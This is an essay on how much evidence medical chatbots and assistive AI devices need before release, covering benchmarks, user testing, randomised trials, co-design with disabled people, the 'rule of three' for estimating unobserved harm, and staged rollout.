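- Nobody should claim a benefit until a trial with a comparison group has found one.
- The people affected must first choose the goals.

The view about automatic tests conflicts with the view about user tests, because both concern what evidence a product needs before release. A person could hold either of those views along with the other two, which concern what a company may claim and who decides what the product is for.

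### Release on automatic tests

Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, makes the best case for quick release in *ChatGPT Health*, where he says that people should compare a medical chatbot with the existing system, "where the alternative may be no physician at all". Laura Adams, an adviser to the National Academy of Medicine, makes the same point to Scientific American about a health system in which some people are uninsured or wait a long time for an appointment. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day already ask ChatGPT about health, according to Axios' *The era of Doctor AI is already here* (2026). If a company holds back a better model for a year of user studies, those people spend the year with a worse one. Automated tests cause almost no delay, because a developer can run thousands of cases overnight and repeat them after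 every change.

Wachter would assess patient-facing AI tools roughly as the United States licenses doctors. He thinks it is neither feasible nor desirable for the FDA to certify every tool, but he doesn't want companies to release whatever passes a benchmark either. Assessors would look at how the developer trained the tool, how it does on standardised tests that simulate realistic problems, and how well it protects privacy and avoids bias. But doctors also spend years treating patients under supervision before they work alone, so a chatbot that has passed only the written tests has met just part of the standard for licensing doctors.

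In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist, and Vinod Khosla, a technology investor, argue that AI alone is likely to outperform both doctors and doctors working with AI at five tasks, including taking a patient's history, diagnosing and managing chronic disease. They think a doctor who corrects a superior AI will tend to make the care worse. If they are right, permanently requiring human supervision would hurt patients.

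The evidence for medical AI comes mostly from written cases. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) lists trials in which models matched or beat doctors at selected reasoning tasks, but concludes that these trials do not establish safety or effectiveness in real care. Deborah Raji, who studies AI auditing at Berkeley, tells Science News in *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* that much of the optimism about these systems came from exam-style benchmarks and is now leading people to try them on patients. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, a reply to Emanuel and Khosla, Ranji says that medicine's decades of trying to improve care by measuring processes are a reason for caution. In the recent Nairobi trial of AI Consult, for example, clinicians made fewer errors in their notes, but their patients didn't clearly recover more often.

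Researchers can also test whether a tool is "better than nothing," and the answer depends on what people would otherwise do. In Bean's experiment, the chatbot users did no better than people who mostly searched the web. People using today's models might do better than the searchers, and someone who can't read a health website might gain more from a chatbot than Bean's participants did. The "better than nothing" argument is weaker for a walking aid, because the alternative is usually a white cane and years of practice.

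Wachter tried ChatGPT Health on his own medical records and got advice close to that of two expert doctors. He thinks that access to records solves part of the problem Bean's participants had. Records supply old test results and diagnoses, but they can't show that today's headache came on suddenly, and Wachter, as a doctor, knows to mention such facts. When a mistake could be fatal, as with new chest pain, he still tells readers to put down the phone and get help. Adam Rodman, a doctor who worked on the AMIE study and also sees value in these tools, discourages people from using AI to triage emergencies, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026).

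### User tests before release

Bean and colleagues recommend "systematic human user testing" before anyone deploys such systems to the public in healthcare, in a passage that Topol quotes in *The Paradox of Medical AI Implementation*. They recommend it because good answers were lost in the conversation between user and model, which no test of the model alone could have revealed. Helen Salisbury, writing in BMJ Future Health (2026), objects to one of their follow-up questions, "why humans fail" when they use these tools, and asks whether the human is really at fault. She has a point, because if half of all users leave out the same symptom, the developer should make the chatbot ask about it.

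*Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots* (Nanavati, Pascher and colleagues, 2024) describes three projects for people with motor impairments: a robot arm that feeds people, a mobile robot that people control from a screen, and an arm that shares control with its user. The researchers learned from people who worked with them for years that the strength of a person's voice can vary from day to day, which affects how well speech recognition works. A benchmark with one recording session per speaker would miss this variation. Yet nearly half of user studies of physically assistive robots include nobody with the disabilities in question.

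A few dozen people using a product for several days will find most of the common faults, though not the rare ones, so a user test before release doesn't have to be a trial.

### Trials before claims of benefit

Eric Topol, a cardiologist, thinks it is easy to justify medical AI uses that extend a web search, such as preparing for an appointment or understanding a prescription. But when a model makes a diagnosis or a treatment plan, he wants prospective studies, ideally randomised, in which independent reviewers judge patients' health outcomes. Jenna Wiens and Anna Goldenberg take a similar view in *Nature Medicine*. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Viewpoint*, they argue that much of the research measures accuracy on old or tightly controlled data, and that technical success doesn't guarantee that a tool will work in patient care.

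The Therabot and PARO trials strongly support requiring a comparison group, because people who had no chatbot or a switched-off robot seal also improved, though by less.

Large trials of medical AI exist, despite the usual objections about cost and delay. Topol mentions one in breast screening with more than 100,000 women, and 44 randomised trials of AI that helps doctors find polyps during a colonoscopy. A trial may not delay access if there isn't enough of the product for everyone. An agency with 900 companion robots and 1,800 applicants has to turn half the applicants away. If it chooses recipients by lottery, the allocation is fair and those who miss out form a comparison group.

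A trial doesn't guarantee that a working tool will reach people. Topol complains that AI for colonoscopy is still not standard practice despite its 44 trials. The requirement also restricts only what a company says. Without a trial, a maker could still release a companion robot and describe it as company for people who live alone, but could not say that it reduces loneliness.

### Goals chosen by the people affected

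A product can pass every test even if its users never wanted what it does. Richard Ladner, a computer scientist quoted by Nanavati and colleagues, wants disabled people on the development team, so that users are "empowered to solve their own accessibility problems". Hundt and colleagues make a related demand about robots for autistic people, whose priorities are very different from the robots' usual aims.

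Two of the robot projects show what people choose when researchers ask them. Before designing the shared-control arm, the researchers interviewed people in their homes and watched how they lived. The participants wanted time alone without a carer, distrusted fully autonomous robots and wanted to stay in control. An autonomous arm might have picked up cups faster, but it would not have been what they wanted. In the mobile-robot project, one man wanted to play with his granddaughter, a goal that no benchmark of household tasks would have included. She had barely acknowledged him before, but after three play sessions with the robot, the two had developed a relationship.

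People can change their goals as they use a product. This matters because they can't ask for something they have never seen. A blind person who has only used beeping aids, for example, may not think to request a description of a shop window. One man used a robot at home for a week at a time, and the researchers added tasks and changed the system as he learned what it could do. A harder problem is that one person's goals may not be another's, and the people who volunteer to set them may be unusual. Letting users choose the goals also doesn't make a product safe.

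### How much harm a small test can rule out

Developers often report that nobody came to harm in a test. How reassuring this is depends on the number of users. If each user independently has the same chance *r* of serious harm, the 95% upper limit on the risk is the value of *r* at which a test with *n* users would have only a 5% chance of harming nobody:

(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

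For more than about 30 users, this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who report operations without complications. The table shows the results of the exact formula for tests of different sizes.

| Users, if none was seriously harmed | Upper limit on the risk | A test of this size |
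|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | Blind participants in *InSight* |
| 10 | 26% | AMIE's pilot phase |
| 14 | 19% | Mobilio |
| 98 | 3% | AMIE's main analysis |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | – |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | – |

Mobilio may be safe, but a test with 14 users is too small to show it. To rule out a risk of serious harm above one in 1,000, a developer would need about 3,000 users, none of whom were seriously harmed. If one user is seriously harmed, the upper limit on the risk rises to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of users, so the developer would need about 4,700 users to rule out the same risk.

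Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a damaged blood vessel. The upper limits on the risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100. He called it premature or even irresponsible to recommend an operation as the method of choice based on one such series.

The formula also works only if researchers would have noticed the harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm, in how many patients and for how long. A week-long test of a companion robot is too short to show whether someone is slowly withdrawing from their friends. The limit applies only under the test's conditions, so the 3% for AMIE covers only chats that a doctor was watching.

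Small tests look more useful if developers can combine the results with earlier evidence. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends doing this, arguing that "it is better to be candid than conservative." Suppose 100 people had already used a very similar walking app without serious harm. If 14 people then tested the new app, also without serious harm, combining the results would lower the upper limit on the rate of serious harm from 19% to 2.6%. Combining them is reasonable if the two apps are alike, but badly misleading if the new one makes a mistake that the old one didn't.

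No test before release could be large enough to rule out rare but serious harm from a popular chatbot. If one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's 40 million daily health users came to serious harm, that would be 40,000 people a day. A rate of one in a million would still mean 40 people a day, and to rule it out, a developer would have to test the chatbot with about three million users and find no serious harm.

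Wachter and Topol both present Waymo's driverless cars as a model of unhurried testing. Wachter writes that the cars have driven more than 200 million miles without causing a human death. By the rule of three, that record is also compatible with a rate of up to 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the US average of a little over one. The evidence is better for more common harms. Topol reports more than 90% fewer serious accidents than with human drivers. Developers of walking aids could likewise learn more from stumbles and near misses, provided that these predict injuries.

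### Few volunteers and many requests

Recruiting disabled people is difficult, and taking part can be hard work for them. Nanavati and colleagues say participants may have to book a carer, arrange a vehicle and move their meals and medicines to fit a laboratory session. Payment often covers the session and sometimes the travel, but not the effort of organising them. Recruitment was slow even for the AMIE study, at a practice with about 40,000 patients, and Brodeur and colleagues raised the payment from $25 to $50 midway. Their participants were also younger than the practice's urgent-care patients in general. People over 60 made more than half of the urgent-care visits there.

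Researchers can take over much of this burden. In the mobile-robot project, ten people with motor impairments controlled the robot from home over the internet. The team with the shared-control arm rented a booth at a rehabilitation trade fair and tested 24 people in four days. The booth was noisy and its wireless connections were poor, and the team lost participants every time the robot broke down.

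Long-term partners reduce the number of newcomers a project has to recruit. Two people with motor impairments worked on the feeding robot from the first ideas to publication. But the partners in all three projects were technology enthusiasts, and someone who has used a robot for two years can no longer show what confuses a beginner. It makes sense to have partners help choose the goals and catch early faults, and to save the scarce newcomers for the final test. Projects should pay partners as they would any colleague, since they do much the same work.

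Automatic tests can also save volunteers time. If a benchmark shows that an app misses most downward steps, a blind volunteer doesn't need to spend an afternoon finding that out. Since volunteers are scarce, it makes sense to run automatic tests first, but the shortage is a poor reason to skip testing with people.

### Risk to participants

A walking aid or a medical chatbot can hurt the people who test it. That risk justifies starting with a few participants, but it can't justify releasing the product untested, because release exposes many more people to the same risk without anyone monitoring them.

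AMIE's researchers began with ten patients, then paused recruitment as planned until staff had read all the transcripts and other data. They found nothing that required a change and went on to the full study. A walking app could go through similar stages, first on a quiet route with a mobility trainer, then on streets the person already knows, and finally on unfamiliar ones. The developers should decide before each stage what result would stop them, because they may be tempted to explain away a bad result afterwards.

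An even earlier step is a silent trial, in which the AI runs in a real clinic but nobody acts on its output. A review led by Adelaide University found that researchers run such trials in widely different ways and lack clear guidelines, according to *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Silent trials also raise an ethical problem, as in Nairobi, where AI Consult silently produced red alerts about a patient who later died. Researchers should agree in advance when someone will tell clinicians about an alert.

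After release, companies need a way for users to report incidents. Reports can reveal kinds of harm that nobody thought to test for, but they are a poor way to estimate how common a harm is, because many people never report it and some never notice it. A blind person who takes the wrong dose after an AI gives a fluent but wrong reading may not know why they feel ill. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says that regulatory guidance on medicines explicitly advises against using spontaneous reports to assign frequencies. To estimate a rate, a company could telephone a random sample of users every few months and ask them all the same questions.

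### Differences within a group

Blind and low-vision people vary so much that an average across a group of them may not describe anyone in it. The 21 participants in *InSight* included a man in his thirties who had been blind since birth, another of about the same age who lost his sight later, and a teenager with up to 30% of normal visual acuity. Some already used a navigation app made for blind people, and others used Apple Maps.

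The rule of three also applies to subgroups, where the evidence is weaker because there are fewer people. If none of the 21 participants had been seriously harmed, the upper limit on the rate of serious harm would be 13% for the whole group, but 63% for the three blind participants. There would be no upper limit for people over 49, because none took part. A developer should therefore claim safety only for the kinds of people who tested the product in sufficient numbers.

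Single-person trials are a good way to test for benefits. Suppose a blind woman uses an obstacle detector for one week of each fortnight, for six fortnights, and a coin toss decides which week. If in every fortnight she has fewer collisions during the week she uses it, she has good reason to keep it, because a useless device would produce that result only 1 time in 64. The result applies to her on her own streets, even if the average user's experience differs. The Boston home trial used a similar design with many people.

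A single-person trial works only when the effect stops soon after the person stops using the device. It would suit an app that describes photos, but not therapy, which is supposed to have lasting effects. It also can't measure the rate of a rare harm, such as being hit by a car, because it won't happen to one person often enough.

### Models that change before a trial ends

Topol concedes that models are out of date by the time journals publish studies of them, and that this gives enthusiasts an excuse to dismiss every poor result. He replies that they should prove the new model is better and publish the results quickly as a preprint. That burden of proof belongs with the company, since it has the new model and wants to sell it.

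A system can change even during a single study. After 50 patients, Brodeur and colleagues switched AMIE's underlying model from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because patients were waiting too long for replies. They expected only a minimal loss of performance, and they may well be right. But only about 50 people used each version, so if the two differ in safety, the upper limit on the rate of safety problems is about 6% for each version instead of 3%.

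Nobody can repeat a year-long trial after every update, and it would rarely be necessary. How much to retest should depend on what has changed:

- After any update, the developer can rerun the automatic tests and compare the old and new versions on the same cases, especially those that could injure someone.
- If the product now talks to people differently, or uses a different model, a small group of intended users should try it again.
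- If it now does something new, such as advising on doses as well as reading labels, the old evidence doesn't cover that use and the developer needs new evidence.

A company with many users can also give an update to a randomly chosen half of them for a few weeks and compare the two groups. Some findings still apply after a model is replaced. For example, cane users will need to hear traffic even if the software that guides them with beeps improves greatly.

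### What each claim requires

Brady reports in *Nature editorial calls for scientific evidence validating medical AI* that, according to the *Nature Medicine* editorial, evidence should match the strength of the claim. The table applies this idea to five claims that developers of assistive AI make.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| It can do the task | Automatic or expert-rated tests on material from the intended users and places, with dangerous errors counted separately | Whether people can use it |
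| Intended users can use it | Tests in which members of each main subgroup use it without help, in ordinary settings, alongside their usual aid | Rare harm and lasting benefit |
| It is safe enough | A risk limit stated in advance, enough users to show that the risk is below it, active follow-up and incident reporting | Whether it does any good |
| It improves lives | A trial against a realistic alternative, with an outcome that users value, for as long as the claimed benefit should last | Whether people wanted this kind of help |
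| It is aligned with their needs | Goals and measures that the people affected chose and could have rejected, plus evidence that the product meets those goals safely | Needs of people whom nobody asked |

Work on the last row, the alignment claim, has to start first, because people can't choose a trial's goals after it has finished. This claim is also the hardest to support. It needs evidence of usability and safety, plus a trial if people's goal is to feel less lonely or have fewer collisions. If they want to know the colour of their clothes, a test showing that they get the right answer is enough in place of a trial.

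Companies don't need evidence for all five claims before they release a product. An app that helps people match cushions could reasonably go on sale after automatic tests and a small user study, because a mistake would do little harm. If an app tells people when to cross a road or whether to call an ambulance, intended users should test it first, and the company should then release it in stages with a stated limit on risk. The "no help at all" argument can justify moving through the stages faster, but only for people who have no other help.

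### What the evidence cannot decide

Much of this follows from evidence or arithmetic. Benchmarks don't reliably predict what happens when people use a system, people improve without any product, and a test with 14 users can't rule out a one-in-ten risk. These points hold whether someone wants chatbots released tomorrow or banned.

How much risk is acceptable is a value judgement, and so, in part, is the 95% confidence level in the rule of three. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* points out that researchers can choose another level. If none of 98 users is harmed, the upper limit on the risk of harm is 1.6% at 80% confidence and 4.6% at 99%. Researchers can't use statistics to choose the level, because the choice depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.

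The choice between releasing now and waiting mixes both kinds of question. Let *p* be the probability that a product helps, *b* the number of injuries it would prevent during the delay if it does, and *h* the number it would cause if it doesn't. Release now is the better choice when

*p* × *b* > *w* × (1 − *p*) × *h*

where *w* is how much worse it is to cause an injury than to fail to prevent one. If *p* is 0.7 and *b* and *h* are both 10, the two sides are equal when *w* is about 2.3. Someone who considers the two kinds of injury equally bad would release the product, and someone who considers a caused injury three times as bad would wait. User studies and trials can improve the estimates of *p*, *b* and *h*, but they can't supply *w*.

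The people exposed to the risk have the best claim to choose *w*. A blind adult may accept some danger in order to walk alone, just as sighted people accept some when they cycle to work, and it would be patronising to forbid it. But that person must be told honestly what hasn't been tested, and a company can't accept the risk on their behalf. Three-year-olds and people with advanced dementia can't accept the risk for themselves, so the case for testing before release is stronger for them, even though the tests are harder to run.
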